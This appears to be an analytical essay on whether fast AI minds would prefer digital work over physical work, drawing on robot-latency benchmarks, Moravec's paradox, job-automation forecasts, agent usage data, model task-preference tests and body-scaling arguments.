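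GPT-6 Astra has taken between about 7 and 52 seconds to decide what a robot should do next. It was quickest, at about 7 seconds, when steering through simulated city streets in *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports an average of 18.3 seconds per call on tasks that required memory. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 31.9 seconds across 74 tasks, while Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a trained policy, took 0.11 seconds on the same tasks. The totals in *RoboICL* (2026) imply 36 to 52 seconds per call when Astra controlled the robot alone. These tests differ in their tasks and settings, and the times partly reflect how quickly OpenAI's servers responded.

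In *AgentRoboCritic*, Astra took a median of roughly half a minute to decide on a movement, long enough for a teacup to fall one metre about 70 times. If a person takes half a second to choose a similar movement, Astra's speed-up factor, k, is about 0.016. But agents that succeed at METR's software tasks are typically several times faster than people, so their k is well above 1. The same model can therefore have a high k for programming and a very low k for moving a hand. People also make most movements without deliberating. For example, their grip begins to tighten about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip.

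Many researchers hide the delay by pausing the simulation while the model computes its response. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) used Astra to plan a simulated humanoid's steps. Thirty seconds of movement required 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or 2 hours 46 minutes of waiting. A specialised planner took about 0.08 seconds per plan. Movement took only 0.3 per cent of the total time, so by Amdahl's law a faster robot would hardly have shortened the job.

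The world can't be paused for a real robot, though that does little harm if nothing in the scene moves. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that real tasks took up to about 20 minutes when Astra had to retry and correct itself. Slow retries can still succeed when objects stay in place. In the tests by Du and colleagues, neither Astra nor π0.5 was trained for the specific tasks, and Astra completed every task that π0.5 completed and some that π0.5 did not. About half of Astra's successful runs included a failed action, such as a missed grasp, that it later corrected.

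It doesn't work for anything that has to happen at a particular moment. One simulated task in *Roboclock* (2026) is a titration, in which the robot has to close a lever when the liquid in a flask changes colour. Astra closed it after 60.4 seconds, when the liquid had already turned strongly pink. Claude Opus 5.5 failed the same task by clumsily knocking the lever shut after 0.7 of the required 18 millilitres.

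### Streets that keep moving

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of delay most directly. They ran eight models on the same 36 simulated city routes twice, once with the world paused while the model made each decision and once with pedestrians and vehicles still moving.

| Result on the hardest setting | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
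| Collisions per run while moving or acting | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Collisions per run while deciding | 0 | 34.3 |

Collisions rose about twelvefold, and most of them happened while the model was still computing its next move. The simulator can count one long contact several times, so the 34 collisions may represent fewer than 34 separate accidents. The instructions also differed, since models in the running world were advised to prefer shorter moves, which can mean more decisions and more time standing in the street.

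Slower models generally collided more often. Across the eight models, average response time accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in collisions. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, was an exception. It took 26 seconds per decision, compared with 6.6 for Astra, but had about as many collisions because it chose longer moves and made fewer decisions.

Raising the models from their default reasoning effort to the highest increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. The models' actions were slightly safer, with collisions during movement falling from 6.4 to 5.9, but the longer pauses exposed them to far more traffic. In software, an extra minute of thought usually adds only delay and expense, but on a street the situation may have changed by the time the model answers.

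Engineers can work around much of this. A model can write a short program and let the program react. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) describes a case in which one 4.1-second decision produced code that controlled the robot for 1.4 seconds and finished entering a number. A slow model can also supervise a fast policy, much as people rely on reflexes to adjust their grip. *RoboICL* used a second model to decide when the robot could reuse earlier steps. On a pickup task, this cut Astra's calls from 116 to 60, and successes rose from four out of five to all five. On a block-alignment task, calls fell by a third, but successes dropped from three to two.

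Training can also teach a model to allow for its own delay. Xu and colleagues fixed the delay at three seconds and trained a small open model on demonstrations and its own practice runs. Its collisions fell from 17.8 to 2.0 per 100 metres of progress, although it reacted no faster.

These results make today's gap weaker evidence for the prediction about fast minds. That prediction assumes a mind with k far above 1, for which the physical world is tediously slow, whereas current models are often too slow to keep up with the physical world. They still do best in digital work, partly because a text file doesn't change until they come back to it. A much faster mind would have a different reason to favour software, which is that software can keep up with it.

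Faster models would also affect the two reasons differently. Greater speed will make robots easier to control until models can react as quickly as the physical world requires. Further speed would make waiting for the robot the main drawback only after that point. The original prediction is about minds beyond that point, so Astra's slowness doesn't refute it.

### How much each delay could explain

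A trained policy such as π0.5 reacts in about a tenth of a second, so slow reactions can't explain most of its failures. Its weakness is limited practice. General models have nearly the opposite problem, since they have learned from an enormous amount of digital material but are slow to act.

One comparison gives a rough idea of what more data can do for trained policies. On the memory benchmark RoboMME, training the best policy on the leaderboard with nine times as much data raised its success rate from 60.8 to 75.5 per cent, according to its developers, which removes about three-eighths of the failures. But Astra, a general model, did better still, so collecting more demonstrations was not the only way to improve. Only part of the benefit of extra data can be attributed to slow feedback, because robots and operators would be expensive even if every attempt were instant.

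Slow training feedback also explains slow improvement better than it explains a permanent shortfall. A model whose attempts take a minute each can learn the same things as one whose attempts take a second, if both make the same million attempts and get equally accurate feedback. The slower model finishes much later, unless its developers pay to run more copies at once.

For general models, how much of the gap delay explains depends on what you count. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that Astra solved 17 of 54 tasks with moving scenes when the world kept running and 23 when it was paused. Pausing removed 6 of the 37 failures, or about one in six. In Xu and colleagues' city, pausing removed about a fifth of the runs that failed or had a safety event, but more than 90% of the collisions.

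Delay matters even more when performance is measured as work per hour. In one evaluation cited in the review, real robots took about 100 times as long as a person to complete tasks, and most of that time was deliberation. Faster inference could remove much of this difference without any improvement in the robot or its training.

Astra still failed 31 of the 54 tasks when the environment paused while it decided. The Galbot Team's humanoid also failed all five attempts to cross its obstacle course, even though the researchers paused the physics for every decision and Astra could use feedback from earlier attempts. The specialised planner crossed the same course in 13 seconds.

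## Does Moravec's paradox explain the pattern?

GPT-6 Astra failed most of its moving-scene tasks even when the scene paused until it responded, so something besides delay makes physical skills hard for machines. Moravec offered an explanation in the 1980s. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that much abstract reasoning is easy for machines, while everyday perception and movement are hard. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

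### Old skills and new ones

The contrast surprised the people who built the first computer-controlled robots. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The laboratories' reasoning programs already worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

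Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection kept improving those skills until large parts of the brain did them very efficiently. Every human and most animals have them, so nobody thinks of them as an achievement. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because our brains are bad at it. Human skill is therefore a much lower standard for a programmer to match in chess than in picking up a cup.

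Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

Marvin Minsky added that, in general, "we're least aware of what our minds do best." His example, in the *Easy Things Are Hard* section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, is the block-building robot he worked on at MIT. He and his colleagues needed hundreds of small programs to make it work, and they had difficulty getting it not to reuse a block that was already holding up the tower. A child avoids this without being told, and nobody knows exactly how.

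If people can't observe how they do something, they will underestimate how hard it is, and they can't write the method down. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) notes that nobody posts instructions online for how to move your arm while cleaning a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and no one could put it into words. Minsky's point therefore helps explain the shortage of robot data. Language models learn from what people have written, and people have written very little about the skills they use without thinking.

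### A digital lead for slow machines

Moravec's paradox does not depend on how fast a machine thinks. The robots of the 1970s spent hours handling stationary blocks, so their speed-up factor was far below 1, and computers were already better at logic than at handling objects. The paradox predicts that both slow and fast machines will do better at digital work than at physical work, so this pattern is poor evidence that fast minds are avoiding slow feedback.

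The two explanations also differ on what more speed would do. If perception takes enormous computation, as Moravec thought, faster computers should help robots catch up. He expected machines a thousand times as powerful to give robots the competence of a reptile between 2000 and 2010. He expected robots that learn, then robots that simulate their surroundings, and finally robots that reason to follow at intervals of about a decade. On the slow-feedback account, faster thinking eventually widens the gap, because physical objects still move at the same speed.

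So far, more computing power has helped less than Moravec hoped. Moravec (1998) conceded that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house, the one big exception to his near-term forecasts. He had estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ and says that a single H100, a widely used AI chip, has similar raw power. Robots still can't keep house, so they must also have lacked good algorithms, data or hands.

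Moravec's paradox explains differences within digital work and within physical work better than feedback speed does. AI agents have been much worse at clicking through websites than at programming, although both give quick digital results. Clicking in the right place relies on sight and pointing, which are much older human skills than programming. Among physical tasks, Fung (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* that a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in 2026, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Fung thinks folding a crumpled T-shirt would be a better test of whether robots are ready for everyday life. Folding a shirt is harder for robots than sprinting, even though nearly everyone can fold a shirt and few people can sprint well.

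Sprinting doesn't fit Moravec's evolutionary explanation well, though, since running is as old a skill as any. It may be easier to engineer because a flat track is more predictable than a crumpled shirt. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) gives an example from the roboticist Ken Goldberg, in which a robot pushes a bottle across a table in exactly the same way each time, but the bottle ends up somewhere slightly different. That unpredictability would be a problem for any machine, regardless of how human brains evolved.

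### Has anyone tested it?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, on the website AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested it. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one against the other. AI researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them, which are mostly the ones where people and machines differ.

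Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 400, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are uncorrelated. But researchers don't discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and they spend little time on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. If they ignore those 200, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa, entirely because of how the tasks were selected.

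Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec praised worked in closed domains with fully specified rules and failed elsewhere, because reasoning about the real world needs common sense. Reasoning may be recent and still depend on everything that animal brains learned earlier, in which case nobody can build it separately. He suspects that the limits on AI reasoning come from a lack of verifiers and of knowledge about the world, not from biology. He also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots, since computer vision was a standard example of a problem easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning transformed it in about 2012.

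The selection objection is a good argument against the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against Moravec's original claim, which compared particular skills and explained why one group was harder. Erdil, writing before Narayanan's critique, gives the best answer to the separate question of whether that explanation predicts anything.

Erdil first corrects the mechanism, arguing that evolution must have improved the brain's design and the way it learns rather than written a billion years of experience directly into it. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while storing a strength for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take about 100 terabytes. A skill benefits from these improvements only if it is old and if being better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Basic communication is old but fails the second condition, because being good at it helps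 an animal little when the rest of its species is bad at it.

People are about equally good at skills that evolution has heavily optimized, so they mistake those skills for easy ones. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate a task earlier if the best people are far better at it than the typical person with the same training, and if AI can learn from much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate mathematics, the abstract parts of research, software engineering, novels, music and parts of management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

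Two years later, that order has held up well. Lean's community has certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, AI agents complete software tasks that would take a person a week, and no robot works as a plumber. But data and verifiers alone would have supported much the same forecast, and AI was already improving quickly at programming in 2024. The two views differ more over work such as management, which is recent in evolutionary terms and varies greatly between people but is hard to score. Erdil expects AI to help managers more than it replaces them, partly because good data are scarce. METR found that new models did badly at designing evaluations, which is also recent, abstract work. This suggests that verification matters even where evolution has done little.

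*AI: The Great Flood* quotes a more explicit forecast that Moravec made in 1997. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. If AI rises like a flood, it should reach the peaks last. This forecast is fairly accurate for hand-eye coordination but much less so for social interaction, since chatbots could hold a fluent conversation years before AI proved a famous theorem. Text conversation is only part of social life, but it is a large part.

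### Dishwashers and public relations specialists

Moravec's reversal is about which tasks are hard for a machine. Forecasts about jobs later reversed too. Ten years before ChatGPT became popular, economists expected automation to reach low-paid work first. By 2023, they were finding that language models could do more of the work of well-paid professionals than of lower-paid workers.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the best-known early forecast in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on nine features of each job, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the risk of automation for 702 occupations. By their estimate, 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two, starting with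 transport, office support and factory production.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) covers a similar list of jobs but measures *exposure* instead. It counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. Tasks that also need extra software built around the model count half.

| | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 |
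|---|---|---|
| What they estimated | Chance that machines could do the whole job | Share of tasks a language model could speed up |
| Dishwashers | More at risk than public relations specialists | 6 per cent, the average for jobs needing the least preparation |
| Public relations specialists | Less at risk than dishwashers | 81 per cent |
| Writers and authors | Creative work protected for decades | 83 per cent |
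| Better-paid jobs | Lower risk | Higher exposure on average |

Frey and Osborne took Moravec's paradox into account. They named perception and manipulation as one of three bottlenecks to automation, and expected robots to keep having difficulty in cluttered homes. They also thought software engineering might soon be largely automatable. The other two bottlenecks, creative and social intelligence, have held up less well. They rated dishwashers' jobs as easier to automate than public relations specialists' because washing dishes requires little social skill, but a decade later language models could draft a press release.

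The studies also contradict each other less than the table suggests. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with several earlier measures at once, going from the lowest to the highest risk on Frey and Osborne's scale lowered exposure to language models by only about 4 percentage points. Moving from the bottom quarter of jobs to the top quarter on a separate measure of exposure to robots lowered it by about 17 points. The new scores therefore mostly identify jobs without much physical work. Dishwashers, for example, would score low even if a robot were about to replace them, because a text program can't wash dishes.

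These scores avoid part of Narayanan's complaint about selection, because they cover ordinary job tasks that nobody picked for being interesting to AI researchers. Average exposure rises from 6 per cent in jobs that need up to three months' preparation to 47 per cent in those that need two to four years, which looks like Moravec's reversal. But occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship average 4 per cent, although they take a long time to learn. Jobs that depend heavily on science and critical thinking also scored lower, other skills being equal. Exposure seems to depend more on whether a job is physical than on how hard it is for people.

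AI researchers once expected machines to master tasks in something close to the human order of difficulty, rather than the order Moravec's paradox would suggest. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them in 2016. The typical respondent expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years, drive a truck by 2027, write a bestselling book by 2049 and work as a surgeon by 2053. Winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was expected to take more than thirty years. But by 2025, language models were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while most laundry-folding robots were still slow and confined to laboratories.

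Early employment data fit the newer order better. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. For much of this period, technology companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom, so AI may not account for all of the decline.

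### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson filmed himself doing 15 household tasks that he thought robots could not yet do. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* presents them as bronze, silver and gold challenges in five events, from opening a door to washing a greasy pan. A robot had to complete a task on its own, in a single unedited video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

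He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American. It won gold in three events, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing the pan. It won silver in the other two, for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag.

However, some of the robots were fixed in place. Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table. Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which sets a second round of tasks, still lists the one-handed version of this task as unclaimed. The robot peeled an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules forbid, so the company didn't count it. The robot didn't try to hang up a dress shirt, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

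Holson's rules also reward a single success. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only 52 per cent of the time, although on average they got 72 per cent of the way through a task. At that rate, ten attempts are almost certain to produce at least one good video. A person would rarely fail any of five such chores in a row, but a robot would finish all five less than 4 per cent of the time, if each attempt were independent.

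For comparison, the company used the same demonstrations to train a standard vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots. It never succeeded and got 9 per cent of the way on average. Physical Intelligence concludes that extensive practice with robot data is essential, and that Moravec's paradox is really about scarce data. If so, the paradox is more a reason for the data shortage than a rival to the data explanation. The claim that robot practice is essential has looked less secure since autumn 2026, when general models began to beat trained robot policies on several simulated benchmarks.

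The reversal of difficulty is weakening in one sense, because robots can now sometimes do things that experts thought were years away, but it remains strong for reliability. Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock changes, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. Even so, he has cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

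None of the original tasks required the robot to react quickly, so they tested skill more than speed. Holson's second round tests both. Robots get 46 minutes to put a cover on a duvet, but they have to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, which leaves them well under a second to react.

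## Do agents choose digital work, or do people put them there?

Because robots are unreliable, companies have a reason to put AI agents to work in software, whatever the agents would choose. Usage data show where agents work, but people assign most of that work, so researchers need experiments that give agents a choice to learn what they are inclined to do.

### What the usage data count

Most public data on agents come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to a general survey. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other listed field accounted for more than a few per cent.

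Counting actions gives more weight to jobs with many steps, as Anthropic points out, and programming involves long runs of small file edits. If a coding job took ten times as many actions as any other job, coding could account for half of all actions while making up only one in eleven jobs.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its Claude models, counts conversations instead. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) matched 35 per cent of conversations on its chat website to tasks from computing and mathematical occupations. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced and found that only about a sixth produced code or other technical work. Both figures can be right because a programmer who asks how a piece of software works is doing a computing task but gets an explanation rather than code.

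Two more studies cover agents that began as programming tools. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers Claude Code, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers OpenAI's Codex.

| Data | Sample | Software's share | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 998,481 tool calls, late 2025 to early 2026 | Nearly 50% | Over-counts jobs with many steps |
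| Claude.ai | 1 million conversations, 5–12 February 2026 | 35% | One week, mostly chat rather than agents |
| Claude chat and Cowork, an agent for office work | Continuous sample, spring 2026 | About a sixth | Leaves out Claude Code |
| Claude Code | About 400,000 sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 | 56% write, fix or test code | A programming product; leaves out unattended runs |
| Codex | 4% of outside users, four weeks to 11 June 2026 | Largest group of tasks | A product first built for programmers |

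In every case, privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the work, so a model classified it. Outside researchers can't easily check the results. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that the companies often analyze usage to answer their own questions, and that public datasets overrepresent casual use.

None of these sources can show how AI use as a whole is split between digital and physical work. The counts leave out Waymo's rides, and they miss a warehouse arm that runs a trained policy on its own computer because it makes no calls to Claude. One group of API calls involved moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory, but Anthropic often can't tell whether such actions are real or simulated.

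The data show that people use language models unevenly across occupations. According to Anthropic, computing occupations account for roughly 30 per cent of Claude use but 4 per cent of US employment, while transport, food preparation and construction are under-represented.

### Who picks the task

Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. Even Claude's share of the planning came after a person had opened the session and asked for something.

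Demand for Claude also follows the human calendar. On 14 April, the day before US tax returns were due, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rises from about 35 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends.

Departments inside OpenAI adopted Codex at different times. In January 2026, more than half of the text that AI models produced for engineers already came through Codex, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. In those departments, Codex's share reached about 20 per cent by early April and then rose to 75 per cent within a month, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on a model's abilities, it would look similar wherever the model was available. The same reasoning applies to a model's inclinations,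 since a model drawn to code would be equally drawn to it in the legal department.

An inclination could still affect how an agent does a job. Claude makes about 80 per cent of the decisions about execution, and it might write a script where a person would phone someone. The Codex study wouldn't detect this, because its classifier sorted requests by the outcome the user wanted, not by the tools the agent used. OpenAI also found that over a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. It attributes this to agents making technical work easier for people without technical training. Some of it may instead come from agents' habit of solving problems with code, but the figure doesn't show how much.

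### Why an owner would choose software

Agents with no preference for digital work could still end up in software if their owners earn more there. Suppose that a digital job and a physical job each pay $40 an hour, and that the model costs $5 an hour to run in either. The physical job also needs a $100,000 robot that lasts 10,000 hours, which adds $10 an hour. If the robot causes $200,000 of damage once in that time, liability adds another $20 an hour. The owner earns $35 an hour from the digital job and $5 from the physical one, and would keep choosing digital jobs until they paid less than $10 an hour. The prices are invented, but the calculation doesn't include the agent's preferences or its speed.

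AI developers also decide which abilities to train. Johnston and colleagues write that OpenAI originally designed Codex for software because the work is valuable and its results are comparatively easy to verify. People then found other uses for it. By June 2026 knowledge workers other than software developers made up about 20 per cent of Codex users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). But their reports, spreadsheets and contracts are digital too, so Codex could spread to this work without robots.

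Customers have the most to gain where labour is expensive. Anthropic estimates that US workers who do the kinds of tasks people bring to Claude.ai earn about $48 an hour on average, which is more than the national average.

Customers also tend to hand over the parts of a job that already exist as files. An Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions found that data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of scientists' Claude sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6 per cent of their working time (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, 2026). Scientists ranked gathering data and coming up with ideas as more important to their results than data analysis. The need for physical equipment can't be the whole explanation, because although gathering data often requires a laboratory, coming up with ideas doesn't.

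Equipment makes it more expensive to experiment with new ways of working. Johnston and colleagues compare agents with electric motors. Many factory owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and left everything else in place. The big gains came only after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. An office can try a new way of using agents in an afternoon, but a company that wants robots still has to change its equipment, much as the factory owners did.

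Supervising agents also takes a lot of human time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. An owner who is short of human attention will favour work that a test can check.

Liability and the law also influence where people use agents. Only 0.8 per cent of the API tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and 80 per cent came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. People seem to be giving agents work in which they can undo mistakes. A physical accident is harder to undo, and a regulator can halt part of the work, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. But the law limits digital work too. In most countries, only a licensed person may prescribe a drug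 or represent a client in court, even if a program could do it well.

These reasons weaken the claim that agents want digital work, but not the claim that speed is most useful there. An owner may well choose software work for an agent because the results arrive quickly.

### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) put six language models in a loop and told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote itself a note that became part of its input for the next. Apart from that, it could only store and search memories and message a human operator. Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the runs into three patterns.

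| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 invented a variation on an algorithm inspired by ant trails and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code by reasoning alone and found four bugs. One Gemini run predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by checking its memory instead, and treated the failed prediction as a discovery about itself.

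All of this work was digital, but the models had no physical option. None of them requested more abilities, including a robot. That is only weak evidence that they would choose digital work, because o3 didn't request a way to run its program either, even though one would have been useful.

Messaging the operator was the closest thing to slow feedback, because the run paused until a person answered, while a memory lookup needed only the computer. The models used memory roughly 4 to 30 times as often as they sent messages. This difference may not reflect an aversion to waiting, because the two tools do different jobs and nothing in the set-up seems to have indicated how long a reply took.

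Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the behaviour. People have written many stories in which a machine finds itself free and wonders what it is, and the prompt, which called the model an agent "designed for continuous exploration", encourages a similar story. The consistency within models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Szeider set the randomness of their output close to zero, which made three runs of one model closer to repeats than to three separate choices. Even so, Grok 4 followed a different pattern each time.

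Training text also complicates any test of the prediction. For current models, it probably includes Bostrom's claim that a fast mind would prefer digital objects, along with decades of fiction about AIs that live in networks. A model's stated preference for working in software might only repeat that text.

### Choosing between pairs of tasks

Anthropic reports more systematic tests of its models' preferences in its system cards, the long documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. It included such a test for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, it had models choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks, then checked which features of a task predicted the choice. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, lists a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty as the strongest predictors for every model.

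Mythos Preview's choices had the strongest link with difficulty. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involved more agency, meaning complex work with room to explore independently. *Overview*, from the same set of notes, lists high-stakes ethical dilemmas, introspection about AI and inventing fictional worlds among the model's favourites. A compiler or test suite can't check whether an ethical dilemma has been resolved well, so these would be surprising favourites for a model that chose tasks for quick feedback.

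The choices don't seem random. *Section 5*, another of the notes, reports that the model's stated preferences correlated with internal patterns that researchers associate with emotions. But Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so their preference for helpful and harmless tasks is unsurprising. A later model, Mythos 5, had a greater preference for creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its own self-reports and repeatedly asked the company to check them against evidence about its internal states.

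The reported predictors did not include how long a task takes to return a result or whether it involves physical objects. The tests therefore provide some evidence that models have stable leanings, but hardly any about whether they lean toward quick, digital tasks, as the prediction requires.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that offers an agent equal rewards for digital and physical tasks while varying the feedback delay separately. Such an experiment would not need advanced robots. The digital task could be correcting a setting in a small program, and the physical task could be using a motor to turn a dial until a sensor gives the right reading. Both can return a result within a second, and the experimenter can withhold either result for an hour. The agent should find the tasks equally difficult and have practised both.

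| Choice offered | An agent that avoids delay picks | An agent that favours digital work picks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast digital or slow physical | Digital | Digital |
| Fast digital or fast physical | Either | Digital |
| Slow digital or fast physical | Physical | Digital |
| Slow digital or slow physical | Either | Digital |

Most real choices resemble the first row, where both kinds of agent behave alike. The two kinds choose differently in the third row. An agent with neither inclination would show no consistent choice in any row, and people's decisions would then be the likelier reason for the concentration in software. About 200 independent choices per row would usually be enough to tell a 60 per cent preference from an even split.

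The agent would also need a clock, because a language model has no other way to measure how long it has been paused. Half of the trials could end after a fixed number of tasks and half after a fixed number of hours. If the agent avoided slow tasks only when its hours were limited, it would be maximising its reward rather than showing a dislike of waiting. In that case, letting it start several tasks at once should remove most of the avoidance.

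Neutral labels such as "task A" would reduce the influence of training text about code and robots, though the model would still learn which task was which by doing them. A better control would be to run the same model on faster and slower hardware. Its training would be identical in both cases, so if it avoided slow tasks more often on the faster hardware, training could not explain the difference.

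## Would fast minds stay out of the physical world?

An agent that wants to avoid delay could look for ways to get physical results sooner, rather than staying out of the physical world. It needs that world anyway, because its computers require chips, power and land. Slow work may also become valuable enough to be worth the wait.

### A body one millimetre tall

Bostrom suggested that a fast mind might act on matter through very small, quick manipulators, and Hanson estimated how small they would be. The body a mind finds natural to control shrinks in proportion to the mind's speed, so an em at k = 1,000 would have a body about a millimetre tall.

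Hanson's summary gives only the result, but it follows from how strength and mass change with length, L. A muscle or motor pulls with a force proportional to its cross-section, L², on a lever of length L, so its turning force grows as L³. An arm's resistance to turning grows as its mass times its length squared, or L⁵. Its angular acceleration is therefore proportional to 1/L², and the time it takes to swing through a given angle is proportional to L. The arm's natural frequency, the rate at which it would spring back and forth if bent and released, depends on the square root of stiffness divided by mass. Stiffness grows as L and mass as L³, so the frequency is proportional to 1/L and the time for each oscillation is also proportional to L.

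An arm a thousandth as long can therefore swing a thousand times as often. The table shows scaled-down versions of a person who is 1.7 metres tall and can lift 50 kilograms.

| Speed-up factor | Height | Heaviest lift | Subjective time to fall its own height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 metres | 50 kilograms | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 | 17 centimetres | 500 grams | 1.9 seconds |
| 100 | 1.7 centimetres | 5 grams | 5.9 seconds |
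| 1,000 | 1.7 millimetres | 50 milligrams | 19 seconds |

The last column shows why Hanson says gravity would seem weaker to a small, fast body. Winds would seem stronger, because wind force grows as L² while weight grows as L³. At a thousandth of human height, a breeze pushes a thousand times as hard relative to the body's weight.

At fifty milligrams, about the weight of two grains of rice, this body could not lay a brick or turn a door handle. It also would not travel faster than a person. Its legs would be a thousand times shorter and move a thousand times as often, so it would cover at most the same distance per second. Crossing a ten-metre room at human walking pace would take seven seconds, or two subjective hours. A small body also would not speed up processes that run at their own rate, such as bacterial growth. Bacteria need about 20 minutes to divide even in good conditions, which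 is two subjective weeks at k = 1,000.

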